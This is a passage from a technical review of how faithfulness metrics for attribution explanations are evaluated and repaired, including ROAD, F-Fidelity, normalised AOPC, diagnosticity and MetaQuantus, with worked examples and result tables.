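On CIFAR-10 the repair worked well. With the single colour, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients (an average over noisy copies) ranked last in its family of four under most-relevant-first removal and first under least-relevant-first removal. With the neighbour average, all four methods kept the same rank under both orders, and the SmoothGrad version came first. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because the rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 for most-relevant-first removal and 0.94 for least-relevant-first, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

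The Food-101 results support the claim less well. In ROAD proper, the version without retraining, agreement between the removal orders fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and point out that the methods' accuracy curves often lie so close together that small differences change their order. That may well be true, but it would mean that ROAD can't rank these methods on Food-101.

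Without retraining, the generative network gave the worst agreement on both datasets. It should have given the best if strange inputs and visible masks caused most of the disagreement, because its images looked the most natural of the three and a detector had the most trouble finding the filled-in pixels. A natural-looking fill-in can add errors of its own. Rong and colleagues note that the generator sometimes invents features, such as new markings on a dog, and that it works poorly when most of the image is missing.

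### Fine-tuning on random deletions

ROAR leaks information about the class because it trains each new network on the masks of one explanation method. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training on random masks, which contain no information about the class. It continues training a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10 per cent of the features deleted at random, and uses the same copy for all the explanation methods.

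They also limit the damage during the test. Ordinary metrics delete all of the top s features. F-Fidelity deletes a random half of them, and never more than 10 per cent of the input, so the copy never faces more damage than it met in fine-tuning. For an input with d features, the number deleted is

$$\min(0.5\,s,\ 0.1\,d)$$

If an image has 1,000 pixels and the explanation marks 400 as important, half of those is 200, which exceeds the limit, so the test deletes only 100. It repeats the random choice 50 times and averages the loss of accuracy. A reverse version deletes from the features the explanation marks as unimportant.

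Zheng and colleagues tested whether the repaired rankings were correct as well as consistent by making explanations with a known order. They took a heatmap from an established method and added noise to it, from none to 100 per cent in six steps. A good metric should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation between that order and each metric's ranking when important pixels are removed first. The signs are set so that 1 is perfect and a negative value means the metric tended to rank noisier heatmaps as better. The networks are small image classifiers. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that deletes a random part of the important features without fine-tuning.

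| Metric | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four metrics ranked the heatmaps perfectly when unimportant pixels were removed first, so the numbers in the table also measure agreement between the two removal orders. F-Fidelity raised this agreement in every column. Much of the gain comes from deleting fewer pixels, though, because R-Fidelity did equally well in three of the four columns. Fine-tuning mattered for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for sensor readings from a boiler. For the boiler data, when the least relevant readings were removed first, the correlation rose from 0.22 with plain deletion to 0.53 with R-Fidelity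 and 0.86 with F-Fidelity.

On text, plain deletion left little room for improvement, since it already ranked the spoiled explanations perfectly or almost perfectly on two datasets. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of text models. Blanking 10 per cent of the pixels cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73 to 42 per cent, while blanking 10 per cent of the words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 82 to 80 per cent. They recommend running this check on a model first and using the simpler metric if the model's accuracy holds up. The robustness of text models also limits how far unfamiliar inputs can explain disagreements on text, such as the one Chan and colleagues found for the sentence about the cop story.

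The noise test is easier than the task people want metrics for, because its six heatmaps differ only in how much noise they contain, whereas real explanation methods differ in kind. The expected order is also correct only if the original heatmap was faithful.

### Training the model to expect damage

Gomez and Mouchère change the model before applying explanation methods to it. They train the network on each original image and a damaged copy, choosing at random among four kinds of damage modelled on the metrics: darkening the regions a rough heatmap marks as unimportant, darkening the important ones, blacking out the top regions, or blurring everything except the top regions. In some runs they add adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool the network.

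They also replace the usual training objective with the focal loss,

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

where p is the network's confidence in the correct class. If γ is 2, an image that the network already classifies with 90 per cent confidence counts for a hundredth of its normal loss, so training no longer pushes confident answers towards certainty. This addresses the overconfidence that had helped distort the least-relevant-first scores in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment.

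On average, damaged images raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.06, the focal loss raised it by 0.03, and all the changes together raised it by 0.08. Adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.01. The gains are small for metrics that often start far below the usual threshold.

The averages also obscure that alpha moved in opposite directions for different metrics. On photographs of cars, training with damaged images and the focal loss raised alpha by 0.29, to 0.36, for the metric that darkens important regions, but lowered it by 0.11 for both the metric that darkens unimportant regions and the one that unblurs one patch at a time.

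Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the test images a benchmark needs to rank the same method first with 95 per cent probability. For four methods that build heatmaps from the network's last feature maps, the damaged images and focal loss cut that share from 47 to 29 per cent, although alpha rose by only 0.02. For four perturbation-based methods, alpha rose by 0.11, but the share also rose, from 70 to 76 per cent. A higher alpha evidently doesn't guarantee that a benchmark needs fewer images to rank the same method first.

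All of this concerns whether one metric ranks methods consistently across images. Gomez and Mouchère left agreement between different metrics to future work.

### Rescaling the score for each model

Some ranking disagreement comes from differences between models rather than from strange inputs. Researchers also use AOPC, the average drop in a model's output score as features are removed, to compare how faithfully different models can be explained. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) found eleven studies in leading venues that make this comparison, and argues that it is unsound because the best and worst possible AOPC scores differ from model to model.

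They show this with two models that add up four on/off features. The first gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct attribution for each model is its weights. Deleting the first model's features one at a time, from most to least important, produces cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model depends mostly on one feature.

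Interactions between features make the problem worse. Edin and colleagues give two other models the same weights, 0.7 and 0.3, for two pairs of features. A pair adds its weight to the output if either feature is present in one model, and only if both are present in the other. AOPC can range only from 0.325 to 0.6 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model, so the worst possible explanation of the "both" model outscores the best possible explanation of the "either" model.

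Their repair finds the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the features could achieve for that model and input, and rescales the score to the range between them:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Explanations with the same raw AOPC of 0.725 get different normalised scores on the two additive models. The first model's AOPC ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, so its explanation scores 0.9. That explanation's only error is to swap the two middle features. The second model's AOPC ranges from 0.35 to 0.9, so its explanation scores 0.68. That explanation ranks the dominant feature second, behind one that matters a seventh as much.

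Long texts have too many possible orderings to try them all, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orderings one feature at a time and keeps only the best few partial orderings at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. A text of 512 word pieces took about ten minutes when keeping five.

They applied this to twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalising changed the ranking of the models considerably. Across five datasets, the Kendall correlation between the raw and normalised rankings (1 means identical) ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for comprehensiveness and from 0.43 to 1.0 for sufficiency. The ranking of the attribution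 methods within a model hardly changed, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99.

The ranking of explanations within a model is stable largely because of the formula. For a single model and input, every explanation has the same two limits, so rescaling cannot change how the explanations rank. Only rankings based on averages over many inputs can change. Normalising therefore corrects comparisons between models, but if the two removal orders rank two explanations of one output in opposite ways, they will still do so afterwards.

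### Why agreement is not enough

Critics can accept these gains and still doubt the repaired metrics, because two versions of a removal test share a network, a fill-in and a general design, and so may share an error. If a repair made both removal orders reward the same irrelevant property, their correlation would rise just as it would after an improvement.

There is some evidence that ROAD scores still depend on how a heatmap looks. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers blurred finished heatmaps or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the network, so neither can add information about it. Yet average accuracy under ROAD fell in most comparisons, which counts as an improvement when the most important pixels are removed first. This isn't conclusive, since blurring can also remove noise and leave a more accurate heatmap,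 but it suggests that the shape of the deleted region still affects the score after ROAD has disguised it.

A second objection to every repair that alters the model is that the results may not apply to the original. F-Fidelity scores explanations of the original model on the fine-tuned copy. The copy is almost as accurate on ordinary images, at 73.1 per cent on CIFAR-100 against the original's 73.2, but two models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Zheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with heavier masking reduced the copy's agreement with the original model's predictions. Gomez and Mouchère avoid the mismatch by explaining the model they retrained, but their rankings then apply only to that model. Retraining with damaged images and the focal loss also lowered their bird classifier's accuracy from 76.6 to 73.9 per cent.

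One answer is to deploy the altered model, so that the model being tested is the one people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a way to fine-tune the language model RoBERTa to treat masked words as normal input, with no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. This only helps developers who are willing to train their models this way, and it can't show whether an explanation of an existing model is faithful.

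In the toy review from the first section, the two removal orders disagree because two of the phrases are redundant. A better test procedure has nothing to correct there, since no input is strange, no mask leaks, and the model is the original one. Rong and colleagues concede the related point that one method may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, so perfect agreement between the orders "might not even be desirable".

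### What would show that repairs are enough

Models that only add up their features offer a clean test, because the two removal orders can disagree on such a model only if the procedure is at fault. Researchers could train a network to behave this way, confirm that ordinary metrics disagree about it, and check whether a repaired procedure removes the disagreement and ranks the explanations correctly. On a second network with deliberately redundant features, a good repair should leave the disagreement expected from the redundancy, because that disagreement reflects a real property of the network.

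To remove the disagreement, better test procedures would also have to work on models that haven't been retrained for the test. Different kinds of metrics, such as infidelity and a removal test, would need to rank real explanation methods the same way, including on new datasets. Most published gains are in agreement between two removal orders of a single test. On CIFAR-10, ROAD improved this agreement without retraining, but the gain did not carry over to Food-101.

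## Testing whether a metric prefers real explanations to random ones

Better agreement between two versions of a removal test can't show which metric to trust, because both can be wrong. Chan and colleagues wanted a test that could show this. For the sentence about the cop story, sufficiency and the fraction-of-tokens metric had ranked LIME and word omission in opposite orders, and nobody knows which of those two explanations is more faithful. Comparing LIME with a list of random numbers looks easier, because the random numbers have no connection to the model. A metric that can't distinguish the two isn't very useful.

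### Building pairs with a known winner

Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that F gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that u is more faithful than v, and $u \succ_F v$ means that F scores u as more faithful, then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A perfect metric has a diagnosticity of 1, and a metric that tosses a coin has 0.5.

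Estimating this takes pairs whose more faithful member is known, which is exactly what people disagree about. The relaxed version, ε-diagnosticity, only requires that u be more faithful with a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. Chan and colleagues prove that the relaxed value differs from the true one by less than ε. Suppose the label is wrong in a share ε of the pairs, and let W be the probability that F favours u in those pairs. The measured value is then

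$$D(1-\varepsilon) + W\varepsilon = D + (W - D)\,\varepsilon$$

Since W and D both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed ε.

The test uses a collection of explanation pairs, called a golden set. Each pair contains a real explanation and a random one for the same randomly chosen text. The real one explains the model's prediction using a method chosen at random from six: LIME, word omission, and two versions each of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The random one gives every word a random number between 0 and 1. A metric's estimated diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the real explanation the better score.

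Chan and colleagues argue that ε is small but do not measure it. They reason that real methods draw on the model's behaviour, unlike random numbers, so the real explanation is "highly likely" to be the more faithful one.

### Six metrics and their costs

They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. The classifiers were BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to each task, and a small convolutional network. The datasets were sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News).

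All six metrics remove or keep words, and the report has already described four of them. "Correlation" compares the words' importance scores with the model's probability after each word is removed. "Monotonicity" adds words back from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises along with the scores. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
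|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Single-token flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need one model run for each of their five cut-offs, however long the text is. Correlation and monotonicity need one model run per word, or about 193 for an average IMDB review. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

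They are preferable to monotonicity mainly because they take less computation. With 8,000 pairs, each score has a sampling error of around half a percentage point, and probably more on SST, whose test set has only 1,821 sentences to draw from. Sufficiency and monotonicity differ by 0.3 points on BERT and 0.2 on the convolutional network, which is too little to separate the two.

On BERT, comprehensiveness did better than sufficiency on every dataset. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's representation of each word depends on all the others, so deleting important words disturbs the representation of the whole text. People who think metrics disagree because of unnatural inputs would see that disturbance as a source of error.

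### Why one metric scored 8 per cent

The single-token flip scored far below chance, mostly because of ties. A pair counts in its favour only if deleting the real explanation's top word changes the predicted class and deleting the random one's does not. Deleting one word seldom changes the class. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did so for at most 14 per cent of inputs, and explanations for the rest all score 0. Every ranking for the toy review in the first section got a 0, so the metric's diagnosticity there would be 0.

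Flip rates in Zhou and Shah (2022), *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, show how much ties matter. The study deleted the highest-scored word from SST sentences and recorded how often the decision of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, changed. The rate was 3.4 per cent for random scores and between 10.5 and 26.4 per cent for five standard methods, which averaged about 20 per cent. If the two flips in a pair were independent, the metric would score the real explanation higher in about 20 per cent of pairs and the random one higher in about 3 per cent, and would tie on the rest. Among the pairs that didn't tie, the real explanation would score higher almost nine times in ten.

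A metric that nearly always returns 0 is useless for checking a single explanation, so its low diagnosticity is a fair measure of it for that purpose. The flip rates are still useful for comparing methods over a whole dataset, because rates of 26 and 3 per cent are plainly different.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found the same effect in metrics for explanations written by language models. They made their pairs by editing the model, because random text can't serve as a meaningful explanation. One metric, which replaces the model's written reasoning with filler, scored 0.008 on a fact-checking task when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in the answer's probability. All four metrics they compared this way did better on every task when they recorded the change in probability, though many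 of the scores were still close to 0.5.

### Soft perturbation

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used diagnosticity to judge a new pair of metrics. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat the selected words alike, so two attributions with the same top words in a different order get the same score. They also delete whole words, which creates unfamiliar inputs.

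The soft versions damage each word in proportion to its importance score. A network represents a word as a list of numbers, its embedding. If a word has a score of 0.7, soft sufficiency keeps each of those numbers with a probability of 0.7 and sets the others to zero. Soft comprehensiveness does the opposite and keeps each number with a probability of 0.3. Let $d_{\text{keep}}$ and $d_{\text{remove}}$ be the resulting falls in the model's probability, and $d_0$ the fall when every embedding is zero (a rise counts as 0 throughout). Their formulas then reduce to

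$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{keep}}}{d_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}$$

Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Suppose the model's probability is 0.9 on the full text and 0.5 on the blank one. If the probability is 0.7 in the soft sufficiency test, Soft-NS is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If it is 0.6 in the soft comprehensiveness test, Soft-NC is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

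Zhao and Aletras tested five attribution methods, based on attention or gradients, on four tasks: SST, AG News, biomedical abstracts and reading comprehension. They paired every real explanation with a random one instead of sampling.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, ordinary version | Diagnosticity, soft version | Soft version, range over methods | Soft version, range over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
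| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.514–0.561 | 0.406–0.649 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 | 0.441–0.480 | 0.294–0.560 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the table of results by task, the exceptions were comprehensiveness on reading comprehension and sufficiency on AG News. The soft scores varied much more across tasks than across explanation methods, and their spread across tasks was more than twice that of the ordinary metrics. A good average over four tasks is therefore weak evidence that a soft metric will work on a fifth.

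The soft metrics scored higher than the ordinary ones in this experiment, but 0.529 is barely above chance and 0.462 is below it. The ordinary metrics also scored far lower than they had for Chan and colleagues. Comprehensiveness scored 0.409 here and 0.754 in their study, although both teams used BERT on SST with the same five cut-offs. The teams used different explanation methods and slightly different formulas, and it isn't clear which difference matters more. A diagnosticity score depends on the explanations as well as the metric, so it doesn't carry over from one paper to another.

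Zhao and Aletras offer reasons why ordinary metrics might wrongly favour random scores. In one biomedical abstract, the 20 per cent of words that DeepLIFT ranked highest included many repetitions of a drug's name and of words like "from" and "in", while the randomly chosen words covered more of the text. Removing the random words had a slightly larger effect (0.853 against 0.813). They attribute this to a fault in the metric, but DeepLIFT's explanation may have been poor. Diagnosticity can't distinguish between these possibilities because it assumes that the real explanation is better.

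### A flaw in the soft metrics

The soft metrics also reward attributions for having large scores. Suppose an attribution gives every word a score of 1, so it doesn't distinguish between words at all. Soft sufficiency then keeps the entire text, so $d_{\text{keep}}$ is 0 and Soft-NS is 1, its maximum. Soft comprehensiveness removes the entire text, so Soft-NC is also 1, the same as for blanking the whole text.

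In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured this problem in a version of the metrics adapted to text generation. They explained the outputs of a Llama language model on IMDB reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, and the established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while the established methods got at most 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method did better than random scores (0.138), and it kept 62 words.

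Their repair raises all the scores in an attribution to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and combine the results. After the repair, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the language models tested. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other.

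The flaw matters for diagnosticity because the two explanations in a golden-set pair may differ in the size of their attribution scores as well as in faithfulness. Depending on how researchers scale the real attributions, this difference in size could raise or lower a soft metric's diagnosticity.

### What the golden set leaves out

The proof that ε-diagnosticity is accurate covers only the error from mislabelled pairs, those in which the random explanation is the more faithful one. If 23 per cent of pairs were mislabelled, a perfect metric would score 77 per cent, about what comprehensiveness scored on BERT. Without an estimate of ε, it is impossible to tell how much of comprehensiveness's 23-point shortfall comes from its own errors. Mislabelled pairs are less of a problem for ranking metrics. If most labels are right and each metric is equally accurate on correctly labelled and mislabelled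 pairs, mislabelling shrinks the gaps between metrics without changing their order.

The proof also assumes that a metric is as accurate on the golden set as on other pairs. That is hard to believe, because ranking an explanation above random scores is easy. A metric that always ranked LIME and SHAP above random scores, but ranked them against each other at random, would have perfect diagnosticity on this golden set. It would be useless for choosing between LIME and SHAP, which is the kind of choice people want a metric for. The golden set also has no pair that compares LIME with word omission, so it can't settle the disagreement over the cop story.

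Preferring real explanations to random ones is an easy test, but a metric can still fail it. Zhou and Shah tested a variant of monotonicity that uses the words' order of importance instead of their scores. Random explanations got the best result, 0.599, while real methods got between 0.342 and 0.521. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is fundamentally flawed. Monotonicity itself had passed Chan and colleagues' test with more than 73 per cent, so a small change to a formula may decide whether a metric passes.

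The metrics also overlap somewhat with the methods that supply the real explanations. Word omission scores each word by how far the model's output falls when that word is deleted. Zhou and Shah prove that no attribution can do better than word omission on the single-token flip, or on the rank correlation between an attribution's scores and those same falls. Word omission scored 1.000 on that correlation, and the other methods scored between 0.162 and 0.527. Zhou and Shah also built an explanation method that searches directly for the word order with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If a golden set used this method's explanations as the real ones, comprehensiveness would have a diagnosticity near 1, whether or not it measured faithfulness.

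Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three attribution methods on BERT, changing only how the metric altered the words, and a different method scored best each time. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, scored best when the metric deleted words. A method that substitutes BERT's guesses for words scored best when the metric did the same, and a method that blanks out the surrounding words scored best when the metric blanked out unimportant words.

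About a third of the pairs that Chan and colleagues used came from LIME and word omission, which both work by removing words. Zhao and Aletras used no such method, and ordinary comprehensiveness did much worse in their study. This fits the suspicion that overlap between the explanation methods and the metric inflated the earlier scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. In Zhou and Shah's experiments, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also had higher average comprehensiveness (0.327 and 0.525) than random scores (0.218).

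Chan and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee which of two explanations is more faithful, and they call their approach a first attempt. For future work, they propose testing metrics on transparent models such as linear regression, where the correct explanation is known.

### How researchers have used the results

Later papers have treated good diagnosticity as a general endorsement of a metric. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of how removing attention layers from language models affects their explanations, chose comprehensiveness and sufficiency because Chan and colleagues had found that they give better scores to more faithful explanations and take little compute. But the golden set only pairs explanations of the same model, so it doesn't test whether scores are comparable between a full model and a pruned one. Edin and colleagues' work on normalisation gives a specific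 reason to doubt that they are.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. Their method works because a text without its rationale, or a rationale on its own, looks unlike the model's normal inputs. Comprehensiveness might still rank real explanations above random ones for each version of the model, so high diagnosticity would not rule out the manipulation.

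Other papers have adopted the soft metrics too. *ReAGent* (2024) and *Noiser* (2025) use them to evaluate the attribution methods they propose for language models that generate text. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses both the ordinary and soft versions and describes the soft ones as more robust. All three papers appeared before Huang and Chan showed that random scores could beat established methods on soft sufficiency.

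## Testing whether a metric ignores noise and reacts to disruption

Diagnosticity needs pairs of explanations in which one is presumed better. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, looked for a test that doesn't need this presumption. They first trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, explained its predictions with three methods, and scored the explanations with two faithfulness metrics, faithfulness correlation and pixel-flipping. Pixel-flipping removes the most relevant pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the network's output, so a smaller area is better. One metric ranked the plain gradient first of the three methods and the other ranked it last.

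These scores can't be checked against a correct explanation, a problem that Hedström and colleagues call the Challenge of Unverifiability. It is still possible to change the image or the network by a known amount and measure how the scores change. Hedström and colleagues argue that a good metric's scores should hardly move when the change is trivial and should get worse when it ruins the prediction. Their software, MetaQuantus, tests for both.

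### Minor and disruptive changes

A change is minor if the network still predicts the same class, and disruptive if it predicts a different one. MetaQuantus makes both kinds of change to the input and to the network's weights. The input test adds a random number to every pixel, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. The weights test multiplies every weight by a random number centred on 1, with a spread of, for example, 0.001 for a minor change and 2 for a disruptive one.

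After each change, the explanation method produces a new explanation, still for the class the network originally predicted, and the metric scores it. A metric can fail in two ways. It lacks "noise resilience" if its scores shift after a minor change, and it lacks "adversary reactivity" if they don't respond to a disruptive one. (The adversary here is only heavy random noise.)

Two scores measure each kind of failure. Take N images and one explanation method, and write $\hat q$ for the list of N scores before the change and $q'_k$ for the list after the k-th of K random changes. The intra-consistency score is

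$$\text{IAC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\hat q, q'_k)$$

where p is the p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the images by how much their scores changed and compares the rises with the falls. A low p-value means that so lopsided a result would be rare if rises and falls were equally likely. A high value is therefore good after a minor change. After a disruptive change a low value is good, so MetaQuantus uses 1 − IAC.

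The inter-consistency score brings in all L explanation methods:

$$\text{IEC} = \frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} U_{ij}$$

For minor changes, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if method j keeps its rank on image i, and 0 otherwise. If three methods score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on an image before the noise and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 after it, only the third keeps its rank, so the image contributes 1/3. For disruptive changes, $U_{ij}$ is 1 if the method's score on that image got worse.

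The meta-consistency score is the plain average of the four numbers:

$$\text{MC} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\text{IAC}_{\text{minor}} + \text{IAC}_{\text{disruptive}} + \text{IEC}_{\text{minor}} + \text{IEC}_{\text{disruptive}}\right)$$

On ImageNet, pixel-flipping scored 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863 in the weights test, which average 0.774. It scored 0.623 in the input test, so its overall score is 0.698.

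### Ten metrics on four datasets

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, using the versions in the Quantus software library. Only two of the ten are meant to measure faithfulness, and the others score other desirable qualities of an explanation. The tests used MNIST digits, small pictures of clothes (fMNIST), MNIST digits on photographs (cMNIST) and ImageNet, with networks ranging from small convolutional ones to a ResNet-18. The table gives the ImageNet scores.

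| Category | What the metrics reward | Better metric | Other metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Importance scores that match the network's response to deletions | Pixel-flipping, 0.698 | Faithfulness correlation, 0.480 |
| Randomisation | Explanations that change with the weights or the class | Parameter randomisation, 0.697 | Random logit, 0.604 |
| Complexity | Explanations that concentrate on few pixels | Sparseness, 0.636 | Complexity, 0.562 |
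| Robustness | Explanations that stay stable under small input changes | Local Lipschitz estimate, 0.615 | Max-sensitivity, 0.610 |
| Localisation | Importance that falls inside a box around the object | Relevance mass accuracy, 0.580 | Pointing game, 0.537 |

Pixel-flipping beat faithfulness correlation on the other three datasets too, though by less. Its scores there were between 0.60 and 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for faithfulness correlation. (The paper prints 0.530 for pixel-flipping on the clothes, but the two test scores it reports average 0.611.)

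The two faithfulness metrics did not keep their rankings steady. On the three small datasets, after a minor change, pixel-flipping left an explanation method at its old rank about 30 per cent of the time and faithfulness correlation about 19 per cent. Ranking the six methods at random would give 17 per cent, and most of the other metrics scored above 70 per cent. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the cause is that faithfulness metrics are, as is well known, sensitive to their settings. Another likely cause is that both metrics filled deleted pixels with random values, so their rankings would have changed somewhat even if the image had not. In that case the noise test partly measures the test-retest reliability that Tomsett and colleagues had set aside.

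The localisation metrics had the opposite weakness. The pointing game returns 1 if the most important pixel lies inside the box around the object and 0 if not. On the digits and the clothes, scrambling the network's weights did not change the pointing game's scores. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to the size of the boxes, which cover about 35 per cent of those images on average and up to 64 per cent, so the most important pixel in even a poor heatmap can fall inside one. On cMNIST, where the box covers 25 per cent of the image, the pointing game scored 0.873 in the input test, the highest score of any metric in any single test.

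A comparison of four localisation metrics gave similar patterns on a ResNet-18 and two newer transformer networks. Hedström and colleagues also varied the number of explanation methods from two to four and found that this had limited influence on the scores.

### Whether a metric can score 1

Hedström and colleagues say that a good metric should score close to 1, and observe that none performs optimally. Part of the shortfall comes from the formula. When two lists of scores differ only by chance, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The two faithfulness metrics have 16 intra-consistency scores for minor changes (two metrics, four datasets, two tests), which range from 0.447 to 0.565 and average 0.499.

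A metric whose scores rise about as often as they fall will get roughly 0.5 on this part, however large the changes are. If it is perfect on the other three parts, its meta-consistency is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875. To get 1 on this part, its p-value has to be 1 every time, which in practice means that the noise doesn't change its scores at all. Coarse metrics have an advantage here. The pointing game, for example, can only return 0 or 1, and its intra-consistency for minor changes on cMNIST was 0.967.

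The p-value also penalises a metric for harmless drift in its scores. If the scores of ten images all fall by 0.0001, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, because every score moves in the same direction. With more images, the p-value would be even lower. This probably happened to the complexity metric on MNIST. In the input test, its ranking of the explanation methods did not change, giving an inter-consistency of 1.000, but its intra-consistency was 0.009.

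The bottom of the scale is also well above 0. If a "metric" returns a new random number each time, its scores before and after any change differ only by chance, so both intra-consistency parts average 0.5. Its score gets worse after disruption half the time, and with three explanation methods, as on ImageNet, a method keeps its rank a third of the time. The average of these four parts is 0.458. Faithfulness correlation got 0.480 on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.080, so the test can't distinguish it from random numbers there. This agrees with Gevaert and colleagues' finding that a nearly identical metric's scores on large images varied a lot between repeats.

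The useful range for most metrics on ImageNet is therefore about 0.46 to 0.875, and pixel-flipping's 0.698 is slightly above the middle. The bottom of the range depends on the number of explanation methods. With six methods, as on the small datasets, random numbers would average 0.417, so scores from ImageNet and MNIST aren't directly comparable.

Hedström and colleagues tested two deliberately bad metrics. One returns the same scores whatever the input, and gets 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the four parts. The other draws its scores from one distribution before the change and another after it, and averages about 0.31. They conclude that a metric unrelated to the model or the explanation will show at least one of the two failure modes. This holds for both examples if the four parts are read separately. Averaging the parts hides the first metric's failure, because it gets 0.5, which is higher than the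 average for faithfulness correlation on ImageNet.

### A metric that doesn't use the explanation

The conclusion fails for a different bad metric. Suppose the metric scores the faithfulness of any explanation as the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted. LIME, Integrated Gradients and a blank heatmap then get the same score. This counterexample is original to this reference, and its scores come from reasoning about the formulas, not from running the software.

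Suppose the network is 92 per cent sure that an image shows a frog.

- A minor change moves the confidence to perhaps 91.9 or 92.1 per cent. Over many images the rises and falls should roughly balance, so intra-consistency is about 0.5.
- All explanation methods tie before the change and tie after it, so their ranks don't change and inter-consistency is 1.
- After a disruptive change the network by definition predicts some other class, so its confidence in "frog" is at most 50 per cent. Confidence falls on nearly every image, the p-value is close to 0, and intra-consistency after reversal is about 1.
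- The score of every explanation method gets worse on nearly every image, so inter-consistency is about 1 here as well.

| Metric | IAC, minor | IAC, disruptive | IEC, minor | IEC, disruptive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence (reasoned) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Pixel-flipping, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Same scores whatever the input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
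| Faithfulness correlation, ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |
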